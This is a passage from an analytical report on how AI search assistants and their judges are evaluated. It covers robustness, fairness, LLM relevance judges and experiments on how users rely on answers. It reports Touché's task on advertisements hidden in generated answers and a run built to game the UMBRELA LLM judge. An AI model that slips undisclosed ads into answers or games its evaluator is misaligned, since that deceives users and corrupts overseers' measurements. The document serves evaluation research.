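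R2C2 serves the EU requirement of technical robustness. As part of that requirement, the expert group wanted systems to indicate how likely errors are. But the organisers checked that their document collection contained an answer to every question, so the task does not test whether a system can detect missing evidence. Knafou and colleagues recommend adding questions whose answers are not in the collection.

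### What a "hallucination rate" counts

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they do not know. The firm calls the result the hallucination rate:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions the model did not answer correctly

The name is easy to misread. The calculation leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of the model's answers are false. Suppose one model knows 90 of 100 facts and guesses wrongly on five of the other ten. It makes five false statements, and its rate is 50 per cent. A second model that knows only 20 of the facts and guesses wrongly on eight of the other 80 makes more false statements, eight in all, but its rate is 10 per cent.

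The rate therefore measures whether an assistant avoids guessing, so readers also need its accuracy figure. Avoiding guesses still matters to someone choosing an assistant for health questions, because a wrong guess about a dose is worse than no answer.

### The same question in different words

An assistant that answers correctly only when someone phrases the question well is unreliable in the EU experts' sense. ELOQUENT, the CLEF lab that counts robustness as part of trustworthiness, has tested for this since 2024. *ELOQUENT 2024 — Robustness Task*, by Sahlgren, Karlgren and colleagues, reports on five models that answered 15 sets of English prompts, each set making roughly the same request in different words. GPT-4-turbo then rated, from 0 to 5, how similar in meaning each model's responses to a set were.

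GPT-4-turbo was also one of the five systems tested, and it came first with 56 points out of 75. The others scored between 41 and 45. Since models may give their own output higher scores, this result is weak evidence that GPT-4-turbo was the most consistent. Sahlgren and colleagues tried other graders and got similar scores, but those models also came from OpenAI.

Some of GPT-4-turbo's lead seems genuine. In one set, users asked for help with the rules of football for a game with "college" or "university" friends. The other four models explained American football to users who wrote "college" and soccer to those who wrote "university", while GPT-4-turbo did not switch sports. That set accounts for four points of GPT-4-turbo's 11-point lead over the runner-up. However, a human helper might make the same guess as the other models, since "college" suggests an American.

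Other sets contained questions that were not really equivalent. In one, the user had PTSD, ADHD or just bad feelings after an encounter with a colleague, depending on the question. All five models scored 1 out of 5 because they gave different advice for each condition, as a good adviser should. A consistency score is useful only to the extent that the questions deserve the same answer.

The 2025 edition moved to questions about values and habits. Volunteers and organisers translated its 18 questions into 15 languages. *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 sets of responses from four teams. Some of the variation was harmless or even welcome. For example, Finnish responses about breakfast mentioned *viili*, a fermented milk product, and Danish, Norwegian and Swedish ones mentioned rye bread.

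A more worrying difference appeared in the responses to two questions about a controlling partner, which were worded identically except for the partner's gender. The partner has taken the user's car keys, does not let them see friends alone and now wants to marry them. The table counts responses, and one response can appear in several rows.

| Advice | Controlling boyfriend | Controlling girlfriend |
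|---|---|---|
| Warns about danger | 14 | 4 |
| Suggests leaving | 10 | 7 |
| Suggests compromise | 3 | 5 |
| Suggests professional counselling | 28 | 27 |

One model, Viking, told the user with the controlling girlfriend that they seemed to have a supportive partner. Taking someone's car keys is a warning sign whether the partner is a man or a woman, but the models were much less likely to say so to a man. Women face more severe violence from partners, but that could justify only a small difference in the responses. Many of the responses came from variants of the same few models, so the exact numbers mean little.

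A team from the University of Amsterdam tested tone instead of language. They rewrote each English question in nine styles, such as polite, aggressive or full of jargon, and gave them to GPT-4.1. The model rated the rewritten questions as almost identical in meaning to the originals, with averages of 4.3 to 5.0 out of 5, but rated its own answers as only partly similar, at 3.1 to 3.7. The team also examined by hand one question that asked for a ranking of six societal values, and found that several styles changed which value came first.

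Tone may not be the only cause of the difference, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Karlgren and colleagues do not report how much GPT-4.1's answers varied when the wording stayed the same. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from tone.

These two editions and the 2026 task on cultural variety do not directly test whether answers are true. A model that wrongly recommended antibiotics for colds in every language and tone would therefore look very robust.

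An evaluation could test consistency and correctness together by giving credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly on every try. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. This matters because an assistant with millions of users answers common questions many times.

### Fair exposure

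The different warnings about boyfriends and girlfriends concern fairness to the people who ask. TREC's Fair Ranking track and NTCIR's FairWeb task measure fairness to the people and things that appear in the results. The TREC track began with academic authors, who benefit when readers see their papers. Readers look mostly at the top of a list, so a group of authors can write half of the good papers and still get much less than half of the attention if those papers rank lower.

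Measures of group fairness compare each group's share of exposure with a target share. A simple version is:

Unfairness = √ Σ (Eg − Tg)², summed over the groups

Eg is the group's actual share of exposure and Tg is its target share. Suppose a list contains four equally relevant papers, two from group A and two from group B, and each group's target is half of the exposure. If attention falls with rank as the nDCG discount does, the four positions are worth 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43.

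| Order | Group A's share | Group B's share | Unfairness | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 1 |
| A, B, B, A | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 1 |

Both lists have a perfect nDCG score, so the fairer one is just as useful to the reader. The choice is harder when the groups' papers differ in relevance, because a fairer list may rank a more relevant paper below a less relevant one.

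Someone also has to choose the groups and the targets. Equal shares, shares proportional to the number of relevant papers, and shares proportional to the population can all seem fair, but they give different scores for the same list. For health questions, the groups must not be the opposing answers, because a search engine that gave equal exposure to pages for and against antibiotics for colds would score well on this formula and mislead its users.

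FairWeb has extended the idea from lists to generated text. According to Sakai and colleagues, a subtask in NTCIR's eighteenth round had conversational systems write a text containing a list of entities, which the organisers evaluated for group fairness. This extension is sensible because an assistant that names only three researchers or films gives the rest no exposure.

These tasks serve the EU requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, but only the part that concerns sources.

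### Advertisements hidden in answers

Search engines usually label advertisements in their results, but a written answer can include an advertiser's message in an ordinary sentence. Touché, another CLEF lab, set a task on such messages in 2025. In *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025*, a sample answer about opening an online account with Union Bank praises the rates on the bank's home loans, then returns to accounts. The organisers used GPT-4 to insert these messages into answers from Microsoft Copilot and YouChat.

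Teams could write answers with advertisements that were hard to detect, or build software to detect them. Heineking, Zelch and colleagues (2025) report that a detector missed 28 per cent of the advertisements by the most successful team, but only 0.4 per cent of those in a baseline that added a stock sentence recommending the product to the end of a passage. Blending the advertisement into the text therefore made it much harder to detect, even though the teams used fairly small models.

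In the detection task, teams' software classified 6,748 answers, of which 2,055 contained advertisements. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the reported precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Advertisements missed | Clean answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP, DeBERTa | 0.788 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 500 | 420 |
| Git Gud, DeBERTa Large V2 | 0.983 | 0.473 | 0.639 | 1,080 | 17 |
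| JU-NLP, first MPNet run | 0.305 | 1.000 | 0.467 | 0 | Nearly all 4,693 |

The entry with the highest F1 may not be the best choice for a reader. Someone who wants a warning label might prefer the runner-up, which misses more than half of the advertisements but almost never flags an answer without one. The MPNet run was useless because it flagged practically everything, but its F1 was higher than that of five of the 15 entries.

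Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* also has systems mark the exact words of an advertisement and rewrite the answer without it. People and an LLM then grade the rewritten answer for fluency, relevance and correctness. In the sample, someone asks for a cheap cold brew coffee maker and gets three suggestions followed by an advertisement for a tea bottle, and the correct solution only deletes the advertisement.

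The task serves transparency and the expert group's demand that AI should not deceive people. But it tests whether outsiders can detect an advertisement after the fact, not whether the company discloses it. It would also miss subtler advertising, such as a manufacturer paying to be listed first among the three coffee makers, because the answer would contain no extra sentence for software to find or delete.

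## How reliable human and automatic judgements are

Almost every score in the campaigns depends on a judge deciding whether a page answers a question, a citation supports a sentence or a report conveys a fact. People often disagree about these decisions, and language models often disagree with people. The disagreements usually have little effect on which systems score best, so researchers comparing methods can mostly tolerate them. They affect the scores themselves much more, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a score to certify that an assistant is good enough.

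### How much people disagree

TREC normally has one assessor judge all the documents for a topic, and critics have long objected that a different assessor would have made different choices. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested how much this matters. For topics from TREC-4, two more assessors rejudged a sample of up to 200 documents that the original assessor had judged relevant and 200 judged not relevant.

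Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. If two assessors each pick ten documents and six are the same, the overlap is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports overlaps of around 0.4 between its assessors.

With three opinions on each of 48 topics, there are 3⁴⁸ ways to assemble a complete answer key by choosing one assessor per topic. Voorhees sampled these keys, ranked the TREC-4 runs with each one and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

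τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Here is an invented example with four systems, which make six pairs.

| System | Score with assessor 1's key | Score with assessor 2's key |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The assessors put A and B in opposite orders and agree on the other five pairs, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. If there are no ties, the share of pairs they order differently is (1 − τ) ÷ 2, which here is one in six.

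Voorhees's rankings had a mean τ of 0.938, according to a NIST slide, so only about 3 per cent of pairs changed places. But if a buyer in the invented example requires a score of at least 0.5, two systems pass with the first key and none with the second. Voorhees warns in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that the absolute score changes when the assessor changes, and that only comparisons on the same collection are meaningful.

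Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 2019 TREC collection of short passages. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged its 43 topics, two to a topic, on four grades. Their agreement with the original assessors was poor, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 70 per cent of items and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their κ is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. In this study, κ was only 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades, and about 0.3 after merging the grades into relevant and not relevant. Yet τ was 0.88 to 0.90.

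When the two judges disagreed, often neither was wrong, because the topics were bare search queries such as "is cdg airport in main paris", with no description of what the user wanted. For that query, one researcher accepted passages that placed the airport near Paris in general terms, while the other rejected most passages that gave no travel details.

Parry and colleagues also scored the new judgements against the original ones, as if a search engine had produced them. The new judgements reached an nDCG of about 0.81, barely above the best systems at 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be matching the original assessors' preferences. Systems built on LLMs, the kind most people now want to compare, also shifted most in the rankings when the judges changed.

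### Why a good ranking can rest on poor judgements

Suppose a judge marks answers right or wrong and makes a mistake on a share *e* of them, whichever system wrote them. A system that is right a share *p* of the time will then score:

Observed score = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

When the judge's error rate, *e*, is 0.2, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time scores 0.68, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.56. Given enough questions, the better system will still come first for any *e* below one half. But here its score is 12 percentage points too low, and a fifth of the individual verdicts are wrong.

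A researcher choosing between two ranking methods can tolerate this error in measured accuracy, but a hospital deciding whether patients may use an assistant can't, because under a rule requiring 75 per cent accuracy it would reject a system that meets the requirement. The hospital would also want to know which answers were wrong, and this judge doesn't identify them reliably. An error in measured accuracy would also matter for the accuracy figure that the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare.

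Mistakes also have to affect all systems equally to cancel out. In 2001 Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the human judgements by treating documents drawn at random from the pool as relevant, and the best systems scored like the worst. Random selection favoured documents that many systems had retrieved. This put the best systems at a disadvantage, because they succeed by finding documents that others miss.

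### How an LLM judge works

The TREC tool for automatic relevance judgements is UMBRELA, which reproduces a method that Microsoft has used for its Bing search engine since late 2022. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, print the full prompt. It gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a query and a passage, and asks for a grade from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing the exact answer). The prompt then sets out the steps:

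1. Consider the intent behind the search.
2. Measure how well the passage matches a likely intent.
3. Measure how trustworthy the passage is.
4. Weigh these aspects and decide on a final grade.

Despite the third step, the grade is not a test of trustworthiness. The model is given one passage without its surroundings, and the grade descriptions cover only whether the passage answers the query. The blog post that credits antibiotics with curing a cold fits the description of a 3. The model returns only the grade, without reasoning, so nobody can tell whether trust affected it.

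On five years of TREC's Deep Learning track, UMBRELA showed the same pattern as the human judges: its labels often differed from the assessors' (κ between 0.31 and 0.37 on four grades), but they ranked systems in a similar order (τ between 0.87 and 0.94). It matched the assessors on about 75 per cent of the passages they had called irrelevant and on only 30 per cent of those they had called highly relevant.

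GPT-4o's κ on the 2019 collection was 0.36, well above that of the eight researchers. This difference is weaker evidence for GPT-4o than it appears, because the researchers rejudged a harder selection with fewer plainly irrelevant passages. The published judgements may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

### People and models in the 2024 RAG track

The 2024 RAG track was a fairer test because its topics were new. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, compared rankings of 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST's assessors judged 27 topics without help from UMBRELA. On those topics, τ between the human and UMBRELA rankings was 0.89 for nDCG over the top 20 passages. τ computed separately for each topic averaged only 0.55, so on a typical topic more than a fifth of the pairs of runs changed order.

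UMBRELA was also more lenient than the human assessors. Of the passages it graded as perfect, assessors agreed on 263 and marked 384 down to highly relevant. But the assessors made some mistakes too. For a query about cancer rates on the "east coast", one assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, while UMBRELA rejected the passage.

For other topics, assessors saw only the passages that had passed UMBRELA's filter, in some cases with its grades attached. This cut their workload by about 40 per cent but did not visibly improve the rankings, and the team concluded that UMBRELA could replace people for ranking runs. The evidence that human help adds nothing is weak, because each procedure covered different topics. The budget also did not cover a second human assessor, so nobody knows whether two people would have agreed any better than a person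 and UMBRELA did.

*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* reports that automatic nugget scoring gave results similar to human scoring at the level of whole runs, with τ ranging from 0.73 to 0.90 depending on the human procedure used for comparison.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 11,000 human judgements of how well answers from 45 submissions on 36 topics were supported. Assessors judged 22 of the topics without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts.

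| Does the citation back the sentence? | Human assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 2,752 | 3,110 |
| Partly | 1,652 | 2,421 |
| Not at all | 2,338 | 1,211 |

People and GPT-4o gave the same grade to 56 per cent of the pairs. From the totals in the table, chance would produce about 34 per cent agreement, so κ is roughly 0.33. Their rankings of submissions agreed much better, with τ above 0.79. But GPT-4o marked about half as many sentences as unsupported as people did. If full support scores one point and partial support half a point, the same answers average 0.53 from people and 0.64 from GPT-4o. RAGTIME's LLM judge also scored the run with the best sentence support higher than people did.

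On the other 14 topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72 per cent. The model may have helped them notice things, or they may have deferred to it, and the figures can't show which.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person reassess 537 pairs to see whether GPT-4o or the original assessor had been right. This person agreed more with GPT-4o (κ of 0.27, in one comparison) than with the original assessor (0.07), which suggests that NIST's assessors made a fair number of mistakes. Still, 0.27 is low, and only one person did the reassessment.

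### Forty-two judges on the same passages

The LLMJudge collection shows that a high τ is weak evidence that automatic judgements are reliable. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) gathered 42 sets of automatic relevance judgements from eight teams. Each set grades the same 4,423 pairs of queries and passages, covering 25 queries. The table shows five of the sets.

| Judge | κ with human grades | τ for the ranking of systems |
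|---|---|---|
| willia-umbrela1 (GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt) | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| h2oloo-zeroshot1 (small Llama model trained on earlier TREC judgements) | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct0 (small Llama model, no extra training) | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| prophet-setting2 (small Llama model trained on earlier TREC judgements) | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| TREMA-nuggets (checks passages for key facts) | 0.06 | 0.87 |

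The judge that agrees best with people (the highest κ) ranks systems less accurately (a lower τ) than three of the others. TREMA-nuggets agreed with people barely more often than chance would predict, but it put about 93 per cent of the pairs of systems in the right order. NISTRetrieval-instruct0 had a κ of exactly zero on which passages deserve the top grade, presumably because it never awarded that grade, but it ranked systems better than GPT-4o did.

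So τ is a poor way to choose a judge when individual verdicts matter. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after testing 54 LLM judges. Of these, 36 passed a test based on correlation with human scores, but only 27 also passed a stricter test based on κ.

### The case against LLM judges

Soboroff objects to using models as judges on the grounds that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, since a search engine and a judge both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were the best available judge, its owner would use it as the search engine. Scoring other systems against its judgements would then measure how closely they resemble that model.

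Using a language model's judgements as the answer key limits what the scores can show, because no system can score higher than the model that made the key. Suppose that model wrongly rejects a useful passage about colds because the wording is unusual. A newer model that retrieves the passage then loses marks for a correct result. Human judgements impose the same limit, but human understanding is a sensible ideal for systems that serve people, and the understanding of a language model from a particular year is not. GPT-4o's grades from 2024 already have this problem, since current models are much more capable.

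The second objection is circularity, which arises when a system ranks results with the same model that judges them. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated this with the runs from the RAG track. They reordered every run by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the runs with the same grades. Twelve systems got an nDCG above 0.95, though they scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on human judgements. Among the top 60 systems, τ between the automatic and human rankings fell from about 0.84 to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

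This is a worst case, because real contestants would seldom have the judge's exact grades. But it could happen without anyone cheating. Reordering the runs by UMBRELA's grades also improved them according to human judges, so an honest developer has good reason to do it.

People can also game automatic scoring. A University of Waterloo team entered a run designed to do this, and it ranked fifth when UMBRELA graded it and 28th when people did. Outside the campaigns, people who write web pages have an incentive to do the same. Rahmani and colleagues cite experiments in which LLM judges were more likely to judge an irrelevant text relevant if it contained the query.

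Clarke and Dietz also found that UMBRELA was worst at distinguishing between good systems. The overall τ of 0.89 included many weak runs that any judge could place near the bottom. Among the 20 best runs, τ was 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the human assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the best runs have similar scores and people judged only 27 topics. Two human assessors might also have disagreed about the top 20. But researchers usually claim progress by beating the best existing system, and UMBRELA is not very reliable for that comparison.

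### Replies and remedies

Alaofi and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by describing the LLM judge as "slow search". A large model that is too slow for live use can check the work of a faster one, as long as human judgements anchor the process. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) considers the same defence but notes that it is limited because a developer can run a computationally demanding judge over just the top few documents. Assistants that take minutes to research an answer have time to run it over many more.

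Alaofi and colleagues also point out that, unlike human assessors, a model doesn't tire or forget its earlier decisions. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but it helps accuracy less, because a model with a consistent bias makes the same mistake every time, and such mistakes don't average out.

A better remedy is to give the judge information that the systems being evaluated lack. Soboroff accepts LLM judgements on this condition, for example from a model trained on human judgements of the test topics. Similarly, when the automatic judge for DRAGUN, TREC's task on assessing news, compares a system's question with one from the assessors' rubric, it is also given 40 other questions whose similarity to that rubric question people have already graded. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a separate small judge for each topic. These judges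 agreed with people considerably better than prompted LLMs did, although the gain in ranking systems was modest. All of these methods need human judgements for each new topic, so they reduce the human work but don't eliminate it.

To certify a single system, people can check a random sample of its output and use the results to correct the automatic score. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 800 of an assistant's 1,000 sentences as supported. People then grade a random 100 of those 1,000 sentences without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge accepted 12 that people rejected and rejected two that people accepted. Its score is therefore about ten percentage points too high, and the corrected score is 70 per cent, give or take seven points. A larger sample would narrow the margin, but the correction does not identify which of the other 900 verdicts are wrong.

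### Contests for judges

The campaigns now test automatic judges much as they test search engines. In TREC's AutoJudge track, new in 2026, participants' judges grade the runs submitted to that year's other tracks before the human assessments come out, so no model can have memorised the answers. According to NIST, the organisers then rank the judges by their correlation with the human results and analyse how they fail. The judges' labels were due in mid-September, and no ranking is public yet.

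RAG4Reports' 2026 workshop, *RAG for Report Generation*, set a similar task using RAGTIME reports that people had already assessed. Participants ranked the systems that wrote the reports, for each request and overall. Some judges received a list of essential facts that people had compiled, and others worked without one. The comparison should show how much of the human work is worth keeping. The website gives the rules but no scores.

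NTCIR's counterpart is AEOLLM (Automatic Evaluation of LLMs). NTCIR lists the second edition, AEOLLM-2, as one of six core tasks in its current round, which has not yet held its closing conference.

RAG4Reports scores its judges only on how well they rank systems, and AutoJudge also ranks its judges by correlation. The LLMJudge results suggest that these scores will barely separate careful judges from careless ones. AutoJudge's analysis of failures may be more useful than its leaderboard.

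ELOQUENT's 2025 Sensemaking task tested judges more directly by giving them bad answers to catch. It imitated a school exam, in which some systems wrote questions about a text, others answered them and others marked the answers. The texts included textbooks, lecture recordings and fact-checks in four languages. Only two judges took part, but Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, found that LLM judges accepted garbled question-and-answer pairs and answers to the wrong question. A judge with this fault could still rank ordinary systems well, since few of them produce garbled text. But it would be a poor choice for checking an assistant's citations or medical advice, where the aim is to catch rare bad answers.

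### Is truth harder to judge than relevance?

Relevance depends on what the person asking finds useful, so a model that agrees with people about relevance is right almost by definition. Truth doesn't depend on what people believe, so a model can agree with them and still be wrong. If ten assessors all believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that agreed with them would have a perfect κ, and one that correctly disagreed would have a lower κ. Judges of truth need to be tested against expert answers, since a high κ with ordinary assessors is weak evidence of accuracy.

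Judging an answer is easier with an answer key. If doctors have written one, the judge only has to decide whether an answer reaches the same conclusion, which requires much less knowledge than answering the question. Researchers still have to choose how to make that comparison. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on how well language models express uncertainty, all of which needed a way to decide whether an answer was correct. Twenty-six used an LLM judge, but their models and prompts varied widely, so "correct" meant slightly different things in different papers.

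An automatic judge that has a source but no answer key can only measure how well the source supports an answer, and GPT-4o matched people's judgements of support on 56 per cent of pairs. If the judge has neither, it has to check the facts itself. Systems struggled with fact-checking in CheckThat!'s task on numerical claims, and in SciClaimEval even when given all the evidence.

Those results suggest that judging truth without an answer key is harder to automate than judging relevance, but they can't show by how much, because they use different measures and material from the relevance studies. A study of summaries of court decisions, described in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), points the other way. An LLM's scores had a correlation of up to 0.30 with lawyers' scores on concrete points such as which articles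 of law applied, but only 0.07 on clarity and coherence. Both correlations are low, but the model agreed with the lawyers less on matters of taste than on points that someone could look up.

Settled factual questions have an advantage over relevance because they can avoid Soboroff's ceiling. He notes that an LLM can outscore most people in an exam because the candidates don't write the answer key. With a key based on clinical trials, evaluators can likewise find that an assistant answers questions about colds more accurately than the people who would otherwise have judged it.

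## Experiments on how people use correct and incorrect answers

A reliable judge can establish that an assistant gives correct advice about colds, but not that the people who ask for it will make the right decision. They may leave out a symptom, misread the answer or follow a wrong one. In randomised experiments, people made worse decisions with mostly incorrect search results than with no results. An assistant's accuracy did not reliably predict its users' accuracy, and adding links to an answer raised people's trust in it even when the links were wrong.

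### Following and overriding advice

In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap* (Benk, Wettstein and colleagues, 2025), 379 people rated what matters in a language model. Privacy averaged 87 out of 100 and performance 76. The ratings don't measure whether people would notice bad advice.

Experimenters look at decisions instead. People rely on a system appropriately if they follow its correct advice and override its incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names the four possible outcomes:

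| | User follows the advice | User overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
| Advice is incorrect | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

If there are only two options, the user's accuracy depends on three numbers:

User accuracy = p × f + (1 − p) × o

Here *p* is the share of advice that is correct, *f* is the share of correct advice the user follows, and *o* is the share of incorrect advice the user overrides. Suppose a user follows 90 per cent of correct advice and overrides 30 per cent of incorrect advice. If the assistant is right half the time, the user will be right 60 per cent of the time, which is better than if they followed all the advice. If the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, the user will be right 84 per cent of the time, and would do better to follow all the advice. Making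 users more suspicious therefore helps only if they can direct their suspicion at the incorrect advice.

### Search results tilted towards correct or incorrect information

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments works, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. According to Cochrane reviews, five of the treatments help and five do not. The students could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive", so "inconclusive" was always wrong.

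Each student judged two treatments without any search results. For the other eight treatments, they saw a page of ten results, of which either eight or two were correct. The researchers also varied whether the first correct result was at the top or third. They counted a decision as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth.

| Correct results out of ten | Place of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
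|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | First | 70% | 6% |
| Eight | Third | 59% | 13% |
| No results shown | – | 43% | 20% |
| Two | First | 23% | 35% |
| Two | Third | 23% | 41% |

Overall, the students were right 65 per cent of the time with mostly correct results and 23 per cent with mostly incorrect ones. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33 per cent of the time. When asked about cinnamon, which does not help diabetes, half of the students who saw no results on it answered correctly, but none of those who saw mostly incorrect results did.

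In every condition, all ten results were about the treatment. If they had been graded only for relevance, all four lists could have had the same nDCG, although the share of participants' decisions that were correct ranged from 23 to 70 per cent. Pogacar and colleagues concluded that an incorrect page should count as a negative gain, whereas standard measures give a bad page no less than zero. Mark Smucker and Charles Clarke, two of the team, later helped organise TREC's health track, which scores harmful results separately.

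The evidence that putting a correct result first helped is weaker, because the difference was not statistically significant. The students also leaned towards saying that treatments work. When they saw search results, they correctly judged 55 per cent of the helpful treatments and 33 per cent of the unhelpful ones. Some of this gap may come from the materials, because the researchers could not always find eight pages saying that a treatment does not work and used pages about side effects instead. But the students also showed a smaller gap in the same direction when they saw no results (48 against 38 per cent).

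### One answer in place of a list

If eight of ten search results are wrong, the user still has two right ones, but an assistant may give a wrong answer with nothing to contradict it. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared search engines and assistants in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, using 90 online workers. Each worker made five choices between pairs of SUVs, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Of the 90, 51 were randomly assigned a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which showed no sources, and the rest used an ordinary search engine built on Bing.

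| | Ordinary search | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice where GPT-3.5 tended to err | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The researchers picked the last pair because GPT-3.5 often gave one car's cargo space with the seats up instead of down. The result therefore shows how people choose when the model is wrong, not how often it is wrong. All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car. The other 24 chose correctly because their queries happened to produce correct answers. In the formula above, *o* was zero.

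The users did not seem to notice: they rated the tool's results about as reliable as the search engine's and liked using the tool much more. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would have concluded that the assistant was the better product.

### A system's accuracy and its users' accuracy

People can also do badly when the model they use is right. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom used one of three language models. The models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but the people using them were no better than a control group at choosing an appropriate course of action, and worse at identifying the relevant conditions. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since updated) summarizes the trial and attributes these results to users and models exchanging incomplete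 information and to users having trouble applying the models' suggestions.

Physicians can have the same problem. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their reasoning, although the model performed strongly on its own.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured the gap in more detail. They recruited 650 online workers to answer multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some by chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They also asked the models the same 396 questions directly. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Its users were only five to nine points more accurate than Llama's users, depending on whether they had to try each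 question alone first.

The difference narrowed partly because people left out parts of the question when they typed it, which wasted some of GPT-4o's ability. People also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, so the assistant helped, though less than its own score suggested.

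The testing method also affected how closely the models' scores matched their users' scores. When Chang and colleagues made the models reply with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the two scores differed by 21 points on average. Letting the models answer freely cut the difference to 10 points. Even then, the correlation between the two scores across questions was only about 0.45, whereas it would have been around 0.9 if users had simply reproduced the model's performance.

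Evaluation campaigns are likely to have a similar gap, because organisers write out each information need in full. A person with a cold may type "antibiotics?" without mentioning a fever that has lasted a week, which a good assistant could ask about. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a trial of this idea that randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a symptom-checking assistant in the Fitbit app. The researchers expected at least one version designed to ask follow-up questions to produce better lists of possible diagnoses than a conversation led by the user. This trial is a more realistic test of the assistant, but a better list of diagnoses does not guarantee that the patient will make a better decision.

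### Links that nobody opens

Citations are supposed to let readers check an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT-4 ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some saw random links taken from other people's questions.

Citations raised participants' trust in an answer, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants checked citations on fewer than 10 per cent of the answers that had them, even though checking only meant hovering over a number to see the web address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose citations they had checked. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

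*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults saw text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects. Adding references raised trust and willingness to share the answer, and invented or broken references did so as much as valid ones.

Ding and colleagues report that random citations, which were links from other people's questions, raised trust, but by less than valid ones. Li and Aral found that invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. The results probably differ because a link from someone else's question often looks out of place, while an invented reference can look exactly right.

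References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation policy, oversight of the police and jobs lost to AI, but not in answers about the other six subjects, which included healthcare and vaccines. Splitting the data nine ways makes real effects harder to detect, so this isn't good evidence that references don't affect trust in health answers. But it is a reason not to apply the average effect to medical advice. Both experiments measured how much trust people said they had, and didn't test whether bad citations led to worse decisions.

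### What reduces undue reliance

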